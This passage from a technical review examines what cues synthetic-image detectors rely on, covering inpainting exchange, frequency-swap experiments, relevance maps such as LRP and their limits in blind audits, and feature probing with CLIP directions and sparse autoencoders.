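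In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) found that splicing an inpainted region into the original photograph leaves a strong trace for tools designed to look for it. They tested methods that mark the edited pixels in an image, and scored the overlap with the true region using F1, where 1 is perfect. One method, CAT-Net, scored 0.89 on spliced images but 0.02 when the model had regenerated the whole picture. By contrast, detectors that give one score for the whole image can recognise many fully regenerated pictures but consistently miss spliced ones.

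Inpainting Exchange therefore removes one kind of evidence and adds another, a mismatch. The mismatch is unlikely to explain the fall in detection, because a detector that used it would have been more likely to flag the image.

Ordinary editing software produces both kinds of picture. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) reports that chat-based tools often regenerate the whole image by default, while *DiffusionPrint* (2026) notes that some other programs blend the edit back into the original. Nebioglu and colleagues edited images with Photoshop's Generative Fill and two open-source tools set to preserve the background. Without any further exchange of pixels, the Corvi detector's accuracy was between 56.7 and 58.1 percent, so a user of these tools can evade a detector unintentionally.

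### Training on exchanged images

If detectors fail because they rely on the background, training on exchanged images should force them to use the inpainted region. The researchers tested this with four networks. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs of one of them, EfficientNet, for different mixtures of inpainted and exchanged training images. The last column shows its accuracy on exchanged images from FLUX.1, which the network had not seen in training.

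| Inpainted : exchanged in training | Test: inpainted | Test: exchanged | Test: exchanged, FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 95.2% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| 50 : 50 | 88.8% | 68.1% | 57.8% |
| 25 : 75 | 86.6% | 69.4% | 58.6% |

Training on exchanged images helped, but not enough for practical use. The best of the four networks reached 75.3 percent on exchanged images, and ten times as much data added only about 7.5 points. A network trained on crops of the regions scored 88.7 percent on similar crops, so the regions contain usable evidence. Finding a small region in a full picture is harder. At an input size of 224 by 224 pixels, a square region covering 4 percent of the image is only about 45 pixels wide.

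Further training on ordinary inpainted images raised B-Free's accuracy on those images from 97.4 to 99.1 percent but cut its accuracy on exchanged images from 81.1 to 62.8 percent. The training apparently taught B-Free to rely more on the background marks, because they make inpainted images easy to recognise.

### Regenerating a photograph at increasing depth

In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) used swaps to study a different group of detectors, built on foundation models. These are large networks trained on broad data for general use, such as CLIP and DINOv3, the latter trained on images alone. To turn a foundation model into a detector, they kept its weights fixed and trained a single layer on its output. They used 162,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and as many photographs, from a version of GenImage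 corrected for the biases that Grommelt and colleagues had found.

These detectors worked well on other generators. Across ten generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, the mean AUC was 0.849 with OpenCLIP, 0.969 with MetaCLIP 2 and 0.988 with the largest DINOv3 model. Training a small set of added weights inside DINOv3 raised the mean to 0.995. One of the generators, PixelDiT, has no autoencoder, yet the largest DINOv3 detector separated its images from photographs almost perfectly, so marks left by a decoder cannot be the detector's only cue.

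The DINOv3 detector's balanced accuracy also stayed fairly stable under resizing and under JPEG compression down to quality 55. Strong blur or noise made it miss more generated images. Passing photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder reduced the share it labelled correctly only slightly, from 97.9 to 95.5 percent.

To see what the detectors responded to, Cozzolino and colleagues generated images with the same content as photographs. They used DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model without adding fresh random noise at each step. The same starting noise always gives the same image, so one can also run the steps backwards (inversion), from an image towards the noise that would produce it.

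Each step works on a code x_t, which contains noise of strength β_t, from 0 for a clean image to almost 1 for pure noise. The network predicts the noise ε in the code. Removing it gives an estimate of the clean code, x_clean, which the method then mixes with the same predicted noise at a new strength β_s:

x_clean = (x_t − √β_t · ε) / √(1 − β_t)

x_s = √(1 − β_s) · x_clean + √β_s · ε

If β_s is 0.36, for example, the new code is 0.8 times the clean estimate plus 0.6 times the noise. Generation moves to lower noise strengths and inversion to higher ones. Inversion is approximate because it uses the noise predicted from the current code, while an exact reversal would need the noise predicted from the next code. The errors build up, and an image regenerated from full depth often differs visibly from the photograph.

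Cozzolino and colleagues therefore stopped the inversion at different depths and regenerated the image from each one, using 1,000 photographs and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Standard measures of similarity to the photograph hardly changed up to about half of the full depth. The detector's average score rose much earlier and passed 0.5 at shallow depths, where the picture still looked the same.

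Every copy goes through the same decoder, whatever the depth, so the decoder's marks alone cannot explain the rise. Mistakes in the visible content, such as impossible shadows, cannot explain it either. The diffusion steps must have left something else in the image. Errors from the approximate inversion could contribute, but the researchers doubt they are the main cause, because the detector was not trained on regenerated images.

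### Joining frequencies from two images

They next asked which frequencies carried the evidence. They took copies regenerated from 40 percent of the full depth and kept only those that the detector classified as generated. They then split each photograph and its copy at a cutoff frequency c and joined the low frequencies of one to the high frequencies of the other. If L_c(x) is the part of image x below the cutoff, the two hybrids are

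h₁ = L_c(photo) + copy − L_c(copy)

h₂ = L_c(copy) + photo − L_c(photo)

With the cutoff at zero, h₁ is the regenerated copy and h₂ is the photograph. As the cutoff rises, each turns into the other.

The detector classified h₁ as a photograph even when only the frequencies from 0 to 0.05 came from the photograph and all higher frequencies came from the generated copy. For h₂, the score rose quickly as more low frequencies came from the copy, then levelled off at a cutoff of about 0.25. The pattern was similar for MetaCLIP 2 and two versions of DINOv3. If the cutoff is in cycles per pixel, as is usual, 0.05 corresponds to waves 20 pixels long, far coarser than the ripples left by upsampling.

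The score may level off at 0.25 simply because the detectors shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a photograph that measured 512 by 512 cannot represent frequencies above about 0.22 cycles per original pixel, so swapping higher ones could hardly affect the score. The experiment therefore does not show whether these networks would use the finest detail if they received it. The result at 0.05 is stronger evidence, because the detector still received generated frequencies between 0.05 and 0.22 and classified the hybrid as a photograph.

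A sharp frequency cutoff can also create ripples beside edges, much as a pasted region can create a seam. Rearranging the first formula shows why this matters little here:

h₁ = copy + L_c(photo − copy)

The filter acts only on the difference between two nearly identical images, so any ripples are faint. The two hybrids are a further control because, as the cutoff rises, h₁ moves towards "photograph" and h₂ towards "generated". A filter effect that always pushed scores in the same direction could not produce both results.

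Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*, deleted frequencies instead of swapping them. On images from ten commercial generators, a DINOv3 detector was up to 16.2 points more accurate with only the low frequencies than with only the high ones. Replacing half of the image patches with their average colour lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while shuffling patches among their neighbours lowered it by 5.6. The researchers conclude that DINOv3 uses the coherence of the whole scene, including its perspective and lighting.

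The two studies agree that low frequencies matter but disagree about what the detector finds there. Shuffling patches disrupts perspective, but it also breaks up every low-frequency pattern in the image and adds new edges, so it cannot show whether the detector relies on cues in the scene or on image statistics. The regenerated copies distinguish the two better, because they kept the photograph's layout and lighting and their scores still rose. The detector therefore does not need scene errors, though they may add evidence in other images.

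### Marks from the decoder and from the diffusion steps

The two swap studies found detectors that depend on different stages of image generation. The Corvi detector flagged 1 percent of photographs and 91 percent of their autoencoder copies, while the DINOv3 detector flagged about 2 percent and 4.5 percent. The autoencoder caused almost all of the spectral shift that Nebioglu and colleagues measured in the background, but the size of a change does not determine how much a detector relies on it. In their measurements, the diffusion steps left the background's code unchanged, so those steps could leave little trace there.

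Results from Mareen and colleagues support the idea that the diffusion steps leave their own marks. They retrained MMFusion, which locates edited regions, on edited pictures that a model had fully regenerated, and its F1 score rose from 0.13 to 0.74. The decoder had produced every pixel of those pictures, so its marks alone would not have revealed which region was new. Part of the improvement could come from learning which objects are likely to be edited, but the score was also high when the edited regions were randomly placed rectangles.

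A detector built on a foundation model can still be influenced by the decoder. C2P-CLIP, which is built on CLIP, flagged 68 percent of autoencoder copies, compared with roughly a quarter of original photographs. Auditors therefore have to test each detector, even when several share the same kind of network.

The DINOv3 detector's cue is neither visible content nor a high-frequency artifact, and nobody has yet described it exactly. Cozzolino and colleagues looked for it in the codes of the regenerated images. They measured effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions the codes vary in. If p_j is the share of the total variance in direction j, it is

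ED = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j)

The measure is 2 when two directions have equal variance and about 1.4 when the variance is split 90 to 10 percent. It fell with depth until about three quarters of full depth, then partly recovered. The regenerated images were less varied than the photographs, which might be what the detector recognises. The researchers did not test this directly by changing how varied the codes were and measuring the score.

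## What relevance maps revealed and what they missed

Swapping frequency bands tests only the bands an auditor thinks to swap. With a relevance map, the auditor doesn't have to guess where to look, because the map traces the detector's score back through the network to the channels or pixels that produced it. Such a map led researchers to an unexpected cue in CNNSpot. In controlled tests, however, people given explanations of this kind mostly failed to recognise a shortcut they had not been told about.

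### Dividing a score among pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, treats the output score as a quantity to share out. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs after multiplying each one by a weight. LRP divides the unit's relevance among those inputs in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the division one layer down until it reaches the pixels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the basic rule. If a unit has relevance R, and input i has the value x_i and the weight w_i, that input receives

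R_i = R · w_i x_i / Σ_k w_k x_k

Suppose a unit with relevance 4 has two inputs, 2 and 1, with weights 3 and 2. The inputs contribute 6 and 2, so they receive proportional relevances of 3 and 1. If the second weight is −2 instead, the contributions are 6 and −2, which sum to 4, so the relevances are also 6 and −2. The negative relevance marks evidence against the verdict. A common variant counts only positive contributions, which gives the first input all 4 and the second nothing. Two maps of the same decision can therefore differ only because the researchers chose different rules.

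If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of its shares from those units. Each division preserves the total, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score.

These maps make a shortcut easy to spot when the cue is in a particular part of the image. Delzer and Bender show heatmaps for a classifier that distinguishes smiling from unsmiling faces. Its training pictures all had a watermark in one corner, usually bolder on the smiling ones. The heatmaps highlight the watermark, and in some pictures they barely highlight the mouth.

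### The colour cue in CNNSpot

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection*, investigated why CNNSpot, trained only on ProGAN images, recognised images from other GANs. They first used LRP and a second method to make pixel heatmaps for generated images that the detector scored at 0.95 or higher. The highlighted pixels looked random. As a control, they made heatmaps of an ordinary object classifier's decisions on the same images, and these highlighted the eyes and whiskers of cats. The methods were working, but a person could not recognise the detector's evidence from its location in the image.

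They therefore stopped LRP partway and looked at the network's channels. A channel is the grid of values that one learned filter produces as it passes over the image, and CNNSpot has about 27,000 of them. For each channel c in a layer, they calculated its share of the layer's relevance, averaged over 1,000 ProGAN images:

ω(c) = average over images of [ positive relevance in c / total absolute relevance in the layer ]

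A channel with 2 units of positive relevance has a share of 0.2 in a layer whose relevances add up to 10 when signs are ignored.

To check the ranking, they set the detector's 114 highest-ranked channels, fewer than one in 200, to zero. The detector then caught 3 percent of ProGAN images and between 11 and 36 percent of images from six GANs not used in its training. When they set 114 random channels to zero, it still caught 96 percent of the ProGAN images and between 85 and 97 percent of the images from the other six. A second detector with a different design, EfficientNet-B0, failed even more completely after losing its top 27 channels.

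That showed which channels mattered, but not what they responded to. For each channel, the researchers found the location with the highest relevance and ran LRP from that unit back to the pixels, which gave a small patch of the image. For many channels, the patches had a consistent colour regardless of which GAN had made the image.

The patches only suggested that the channels respond to colour. Patches of one colour often share other properties too, as orange fur and blue sky each have a typical texture, and a channel might respond to those instead. To test whether colour mattered, Chandrasegaran and colleagues converted the generated images to grayscale, which keeps most of the texture. In both detectors, the median predicted probability that the images were generated fell by more than 89 percent for every unseen GAN. The researchers also compared each top channel's strongest response before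 and after the conversion. Depending on the GAN, the median response changed significantly in 68 to 87 percent of CNNSpot's top channels and in 37 to 52 percent of EfficientNet-B0's. The patches for the remaining channels mostly showed rapid changes in brightness, which fits the frequency traces described earlier.

The size of the drop does not show why colour mattered. Chandrasegaran and colleagues suggest that GANs reproduce rare colours poorly, in which case colour would be a generation trace. But both detectors may instead have learned to treat missing colour as a sign of a photograph, which could also explain why SPAI, a newer detector, is sensitive to grayscale. Colour was not essential, though. When the researchers retrained both detectors with half of all training images in grayscale, removing colour from fakes left their median scores about the same.

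### Cues that have no location

A pixel heatmap shows where the evidence lies in an image. Compression and decoder marks cover the whole picture, so a correct heatmap of them would highlight all of it. Knowing which frequencies matter is more useful, but a pixel heatmap can fail to show this even when it correctly divides the detector's score among the pixels.

A row of four pixels with the values 101, 100, 99 and 100 is a flat scene of brightness 100 plus a faint wave, 1, 0, −1, 0. A detector that detects only that wave could multiply the pixels by the weights 1, 0, −1 and 0 and add the results, giving a score of 101 − 99 = 2. LRP gives the pixels relevances of 101, 0, −99 and 0. If the scene brightens by 100, the relevances change to 201, 0, −199 and 0, but the score is still 2. The scene's brightness dominates the map but has no effect on the score. A map that displays only positive relevance,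 like the LRP heatmaps of CNNSpot, would mark only the first pixel.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) compares relevance maps across many images by clustering similar ones, in the hope that each cluster corresponds to one way the classifier makes decisions. Delzer and Bender illustrate it with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and all other digits white. The maps for zeros fell into two clusters, one for zeros recognised by colour and one for zeros recognised by shape. SpRAy can also cluster relevance from deeper layers, where cues that overlap in the image, such as a background texture and a colour cast, may occupy separate channels.

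The digits formed two clusters because some zeros lacked the shortcut. In GenImage, file format separates the two classes almost perfectly, so clustering either class would probably not produce a second group. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performs poorly with complex cues and with data in which very few examples break the pattern.

### Relevance over frequencies and wavelets

A more direct solution is to assign relevance to frequencies. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, do this by placing two extra steps in front of a trained network. One step converts the signal into frequencies and the other converts it back. The network receives the same input as before and gives the same score, but LRP can now continue from the samples to the frequencies. If v_k(n) is the amount that wave k adds to sample n, and the sample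 has value x_n and relevance R_n, the wave's relevance is

R_k = Σ R_n · v_k(n) / x_n, summed over the samples n

In the four-pixel example, the wave receives 101 · (1/101) + (−99) · (−1/99) = 2. The flat scene receives 100 − 100 = 0, so all the relevance is now on the wave, which determined the score.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method by planting a shortcut. They trained a network to recognise spoken digits from recordings in which only the zeros had background noise. It learned the shortcut and labelled 98 percent of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. When plotted over time, its relevance map looked much like that of a network trained on clean data, except that the silence before and after the word also had relevance. The difference was obvious when relevance was plotted over frequency, because it was concentrated below 50 hertz, where the noise was.

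The method also exposed a cue that nobody had planted in a heartbeat classifier. For one normal beat, the map over time highlighted the sharp spike that cardiologists also examine. The map over frequencies put much of the relevance on frequency zero, the average level of the recording. Frequency zero was also the most relevant frequency for many beats in the test set. As with colour in CNNSpot, an edit could test the finding, for example by shifting the average level and recording how the score changes.

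Frequencies are also easier than pixels to remove from an image. Many methods measure a feature's contribution by comparing the image with a version that lacks the feature, but no pixel value means "absent", since black is also a colour. *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (2024) points out that a frequency can have zero strength. In its example, a network misclassified a picture but labelled it correctly after the 15 frequency components with the highest relevance were removed.

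A plain frequency map loses all information about location. Wavelets are short waves that each cover one place at one scale, so they keep some information about both frequency and location. In *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023) divide an image's wavelet coefficients into 784 regions, weaken random combinations of them, rebuild the image each time and record the model's score. A region's relevance is the share of the variation in the score that it accounts for, alone or together with other regions. The method needs no access to the network's weights. In a picture of a fox, the map separated the fur inside the ear, at a scale of 1 to 2 pixels, from the ear's outline, at 2 to 4 pixels. For a synthetic-image detector, the same division could separate very fine traces from coarser ones.

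The method takes a lot of computation, with 786 runs of the classifier for every random sample it draws, and the maps are only moderately informative. To test them, the researchers removed random sets of features and correlated the fall in the classifier's score with the features' total relevance. For a ResNet-50 object classifier, the correlation was 0.191, which is low but was the best of the nine methods compared. For another network, MobileNet, the wavelet method reached 0.105 and a simpler gradient method 0.279. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster successor that uses gradients and extends the idea to sound and three-dimensional data.

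*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) notes that FreqRISE, an early method that masks frequencies, needs many samples and often gives noisy maps. Learning a mask over whole frequency bands avoids both problems but cannot show when in a signal a frequency mattered.

These experiments used speech, heart recordings and classifiers of ordinary objects. The mathematics also applies to synthetic-image detectors, because a Fourier transform of an image is also linear and reversible. But success in revealing a planted hum below 50 hertz is weak evidence that a map would reveal a faint decoder trace in a photograph.

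### High-frequency noise from the network itself

Many relevance maps rely on the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) found in *Saliency Strikes Back* that these maps contain much more fine detail than maps made by covering parts of the image and recording the score. Much of that detail comes from the network's design.

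The main source of these high frequencies is max-pooling, a step that shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small group. If a group contains 3, 5, 4 and 1, max-pooling passes on the 5, so the whole gradient goes back to that position. Repeated across the grid, this produces a checkerboard. Average-pooling would instead give each position a quarter of the gradient. Muzellec and colleagues found a similar build-up of high frequencies in an untrained network, and a much weaker one after they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling. Shrinking a grid by skipping positions can have a similar effect.

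To fix this, the researchers filter the high frequencies out of the gradient, choosing a cutoff for each network and method. The filtering made the maps of object classifiers better at predicting what happened when they removed or restored pixels.

Object classifiers can rely on shapes that survive blurring, but a synthetic-image detector's evidence may lie in the band that the filter removes, so filtering could hide it. Without the filter, however, an auditor might mistake a checkerboard made by the detector's own pooling layers for one left by a generator's upsampling. Making the same map from an untrained copy of the detector would help tell the two apart, because a pattern that appears in both maps cannot come from what the detector learned.

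### A blind test with planted artifacts

The watermark on the smiling faces and the noise on the spoken zeros were easy to find partly because the people reading the maps knew what to look for. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when readers do not know. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added an artifact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class.

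To find out which networks had learned the artifact, the researchers used a paired edit. They took images that a network had not assigned to the artifact's class, added the artifact, and counted how many moved into that class. They considered a network reliant on the artifact if more than 85 percent of the images moved, and clean if less than 10 percent moved for every artifact and class.

The researchers then applied three types of explanation method. Feature attribution gives each pixel a relevance score, and they used four gradient-based versions but not LRP. TCAV, a concept activation method, measures how strongly a verdict depends on a concept the auditor defines with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a verdict.

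Each pixel map's score is its visual similarity to an ideal map that marks only the artifact, where 1 means identical. The table gives the scores for the hospital tag on images that contained it.

| Method | Hands: network relies on tag | Hands: clean network | Dogs: network relies on tag | Dogs: clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
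| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it, and for dog breeds the two cases were almost indistinguishable. With the plain gradient, maps from the network that ignored the tag were slightly closer to the ideal map than maps from the network that used it. An auditor who treated a highlighted tag as evidence of a shortcut would have reported one in either network.

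Blur was harder to detect than the visible artifacts. All four pixel methods struggled with it, and so did TCAV, even when the researchers supplied blur as the concept to test. TCAV did recognise the tag and the stripes when given those concepts, with fewer false alarms than the pixel maps. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV's results for clean and affected networks were too similar to reveal a problem. Training-point ranking had the same limitation, because it helped only when the auditor chose to examine an image that contained the artifact.

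Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. They warned only one group about possible artifacts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). In the group without a warning, the median rating for a classifier that relied on an artifact was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds, so the explanations made people less enthusiastic but did not lead them to reject it. Training-point ranking also lowered the rating of the clean classifier to 3, so it may simply have made people more doubtful in general. The only median below 3 was a 2, from warned participants who used TCAV.

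Blur is the closest of the three artifacts to the cues in synthetic-image detection. It removes fine detail, as JPEG compression does, and has no outline that would show up in a heatmap. Auditing a hate-speech classifier is easier in this respect because the relevance falls on words, which auditors can read.

### Evidence in the maps that people cannot see

The failure could lie in the maps or in the people reading them. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from the heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind, and was then tested on heatmaps from the remaining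 60. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean that the heatmaps gave it no useful information.

| Images | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes (rendered solids) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98 percent accurate even on images that lacked the artifact and belonged to classes unconnected with it. The heatmaps for those images show nothing a person could recognise as a sign of a problem. The result for noise is the most relevant to image forensics because noise, like a compression trace, covers the whole picture.

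Cardozo and colleagues also criticise how Adebayo and colleagues compared maps. In a toy version of the test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of a maximum of 1 for similarity to the ideal map. The numbers in the hospital-tag table may therefore be a poor guide to how informative the maps were. The study with 200 participants did not use this similarity measure, so the criticism does not affect its result.

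The reply is only partial because the classifier learned from 140 labelled networks, half of them trained with the same artifact that it later had to detect. An auditor who could build such a collection for a synthetic-image detector would already have a particular shortcut in mind, and could test for it far more easily with a paired edit. The classifier may also have used a shortcut itself. Training on noisy images may change a network's gradients whether or not the network relies on the noise, and the classifier could have detected that change.

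### Turning maps into words

In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, published in September 2026, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes tested a way to look for shortcuts without knowing in advance what they were. They trained networks to recognise five kinds of sound. In some training sets, one kind always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. Their method silences or masks short segments of a recording to find which ones affect the score most. It keeps the top tenth, and six audio-language models describe them. A language model then condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into a few concepts, and the method keeps those that at least three of the six models agree on.

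The researchers first established which networks had learned a shortcut, by comparing recordings with and without the second sound. Performance fell significantly for four of the five pairs:

| Sound to recognise | Second sound in training | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
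| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts and did not flag the clock, which the network had not learned to use. It also found none of the second sounds in networks trained without them. This result is better than Adebayo and colleagues', but the two tests differ in several ways. Laughter and speech occur at definite moments and have familiar names. The method was vaguest about wind, the most diffuse of the four. A compression trace in an image may have no distinct patch to isolate and no everyday name.

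The lists also contained concepts that nobody had planted. For applause, the network trained without laughter yielded "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to language models misidentifying the applause itself, and "beep" to music that the method had cut off abruptly. Crowd noise was actually present in 21 of the 30 recordings. Whether using it is a shortcut depends on whether the developers want the network to recognise clapping or audiences.

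## Reading the detector's internal features

A detector converts an image into many internal values before it produces a score. An auditor who can match a pattern in those values to a property such as sharpness or JPEG quality may find a cue that nobody had thought to test. The pattern shows only that a simple classifier could recover the property from those values. Even if the property also correlates with the score, the detector may not use it. It uses the property as a cue only if changing the property changes the score.

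*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bird classifier can still encode the background of a picture after it has largely stopped relying on it. The researchers trained DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, on pictures in which every waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. On the hardest combination of bird and background, its accuracy was 51.6 percent. They then added a training penalty for any change in the output when the internal values moved in the direction that encodes the background. Accuracy on that combination rose to between 93 and 97.7 percent, depending on the form of the penalty. With three of the forms, the researchers could still read the background from the same internal values almost perfectly.

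### Camera and processing traces in general-purpose encoders

Many recent detectors consist of a small trained layer on top of a general-purpose vision encoder such as CLIP. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why such encoders carry information about how a picture was taken and processed. They fitted linear classifiers to the features of networks trained on ImageNet and predicted camera settings and processing settings, such as JPEG quality, well above chance.

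Their explanation is that photographs of similar subjects tend to be taken and processed in similar ways. In the web collection LAION, for example, pictures with captions about football were usually taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Recognising traces of the camera can therefore help a network that is learning to match pictures with subjects.

To test this, they defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They recompressed every training picture with either its class's setting or a random one, and varied how often they used the class's setting. When every setting was random, the trained network could barely identify a picture's JPEG setting. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, it identified the setting more easily. It also encoded resizing, camera make and aperture better, although the researchers had not linked these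 to the classes.

They then measured whether these JPEG compression traces affected classification. For each test picture, they found its nearest neighbours among labelled pictures in the network's feature space and predicted the neighbours' class. In one run, the labelled pictures of the correct class shared the test picture's JPEG setting, and in another, those of the wrong classes did. The gap in accuracy between the two runs widened as the link between compression and class in the training data grew stronger. Changing the compression therefore changed the predicted class.

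The networks with the strongest links were also better at detecting generated images, although the baseline network, trained on ordinary ImageNet, had a mean accuracy of only 57.3 percent. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to processing partly explains why CLIP features work so well for detection. However, many photographs in the older test sets were once JPEGs, so an encoder that is sensitive to compression could also do better by recognising which images had been JPEGs. Sensitivity to processing also can't be the whole explanation, because encoders in the DINO family are less sensitive to such traces than CLIP, yet DINOv3 outperformed CLIP-type models in the tests by Cozzolino and colleagues.

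### Comparing a detector with text descriptions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to place matching pictures and captions close together in one space. A phrase therefore corresponds to a direction in that space, which researchers can compare with image features. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) used such comparisons to look for the photographic properties associated with a detector's scores.

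The SynthCLIC dataset pairs photographs collected for an image-compression competition with synthetic images. A language model described each photograph, and four generators (Imagen 3, two versions of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium) made pictures from the description. The paired images have similar subjects, but their files can still differ in how they were processed.

The detector is a single linear layer on 1,024 values h from CLIP's image encoder. Its output before conversion to a probability is z = w · h + b. To name what goes with a high z, the researchers used 168 pairs of opposite phrases, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". If t₊ and t₋ are CLIP's encodings of the two phrases, the cue direction is

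v = (t₊ − t₋) / |t₊ − t₋|

An image's cue score is c = e · v, where e is the image's position in the 768-dimensional space that CLIP uses for both images and text. The researchers correlated c with z separately for photographs and generated images, then averaged the two correlations. Pooling the classes would be misleading because, if generated images are generally sharper, sharpness will correlate with any good detector's score, even if the detector ignores sharpness.

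Within each class, higher "generated" scores correlated with clean framing (0.33), clean rendering in low light (0.31) and high clarity (0.26). Lower scores correlated with the texture of instant film (0.30), a documentary look (0.22) and legible text (0.20). The detector thus tended to score clean, polished, carefully composed images as more synthetic than messier ones. These correlations are modest. The strongest accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in the score, and the cues overlap.

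The pairs also show how generation changes an image's cue scores. The average change divided by its standard deviation is +0.90 for clean low light, +0.83 for clean framing and −0.71 for instant-film texture. The largest shift, +1.03, was towards "streaked-background panning", a technique in which the photographer follows a moving subject. The generators are unlikely to have added so much panning to pictures of ordinary scenes. CLIP's direction for that phrase may instead respond to something like a smooth background, so even a phrase that matches strongly can be the wrong name for what changed.

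Willi and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on less and less information to find out how much of the evidence the phrases cover. Its AUC was 0.921 with all 1,024 values, 0.893 with the 768 shared values and 0.834 with only the 168 cue scores. The named cues could therefore support a fairly good detector, but the original detector may not use them.

### A detector that ranked GAN images as more real than photographs

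The detector's failure on older images fits the idea that it relies on polish. Its mean average precision (mAP), essentially the area under the precision–recall curve averaged over generators, was 0.92 on SynthCLIC. On the CNNSpot test set, which consists mostly of GAN images, its mAP was 0.42, where guessing would give about 0.5. In a related comparison on CNNSpot, its AUC was 0.094, which means that when a photograph was paired with a generated image, the detector ranked the photograph as more synthetic about 91% of the time.

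Many GAN images in that set are small and visibly flawed. A detector that associates polish with generation would classify them as photographs, and it would probably also flag professional photographs with careful lighting and composition. When the researchers trained the same kind of detector on CNNSpot data, its correlations with the cues were essentially unrelated to the first detector's (rank correlation 0.008). The strongest differences for CNNSpot involved processing and compression. CLIP features therefore supported two quite different rules, depending on the training data.

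Polish correlates with the score, but Willi and colleagues explicitly decline to call any of these cues a cause. An auditor could test some of them with paired edits, for example by adding film grain to a generated picture and recording how the score changes. Framing is harder to test because cropping a picture also changes its subject matter and the amount of resizing. Moving the detector's internal values along a cue direction would not establish that the cue is a cause. For a linear detector, multiplication gives the resulting change in score, but there may be no real change to a photograph that moves its values in exactly that direction.

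### Explanations that change between training runs

It also matters which internal feature is named, because some features change between training runs. Willi and colleagues trained their detector five times from different random starting weights. The decision direction and its cue profile hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.991 between profiles. They also trained a version that sums eight components to produce its score. Its overall direction was stable too, but the profiles of its individual components had an average correlation of only 0.119 between runs.

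This happens because many sets of components have the same sum, just as 5 is both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4. The starting weights determine which set training produces, so an auditor who named the eight components would mostly be describing an arbitrary result of one training run.

A similar problem arose with a third classifier, which chooses a small set of phrases for each image and bases its prediction on them. Its most informative phrases changed with the starting weights. It reached an mAP of 0.85 on SynthCLIC with the 168 photographic pairs and 0.88 with a different list of 3,498 descriptions. The two vocabularies work about equally well, so neither can be the only correct account of the evidence. The phrases also do not explain the linear detector, because this classifier learned directly from the labels.

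### How a sparse autoencoder works

Text directions can name only the properties that someone has written down. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a list of features from the network's own activity, and a person or a language model names them afterwards. For the values x at one layer of the network, a typical SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry f_j is the strength of one feature, and column j of W_d is the direction that this feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

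L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ |f_j|

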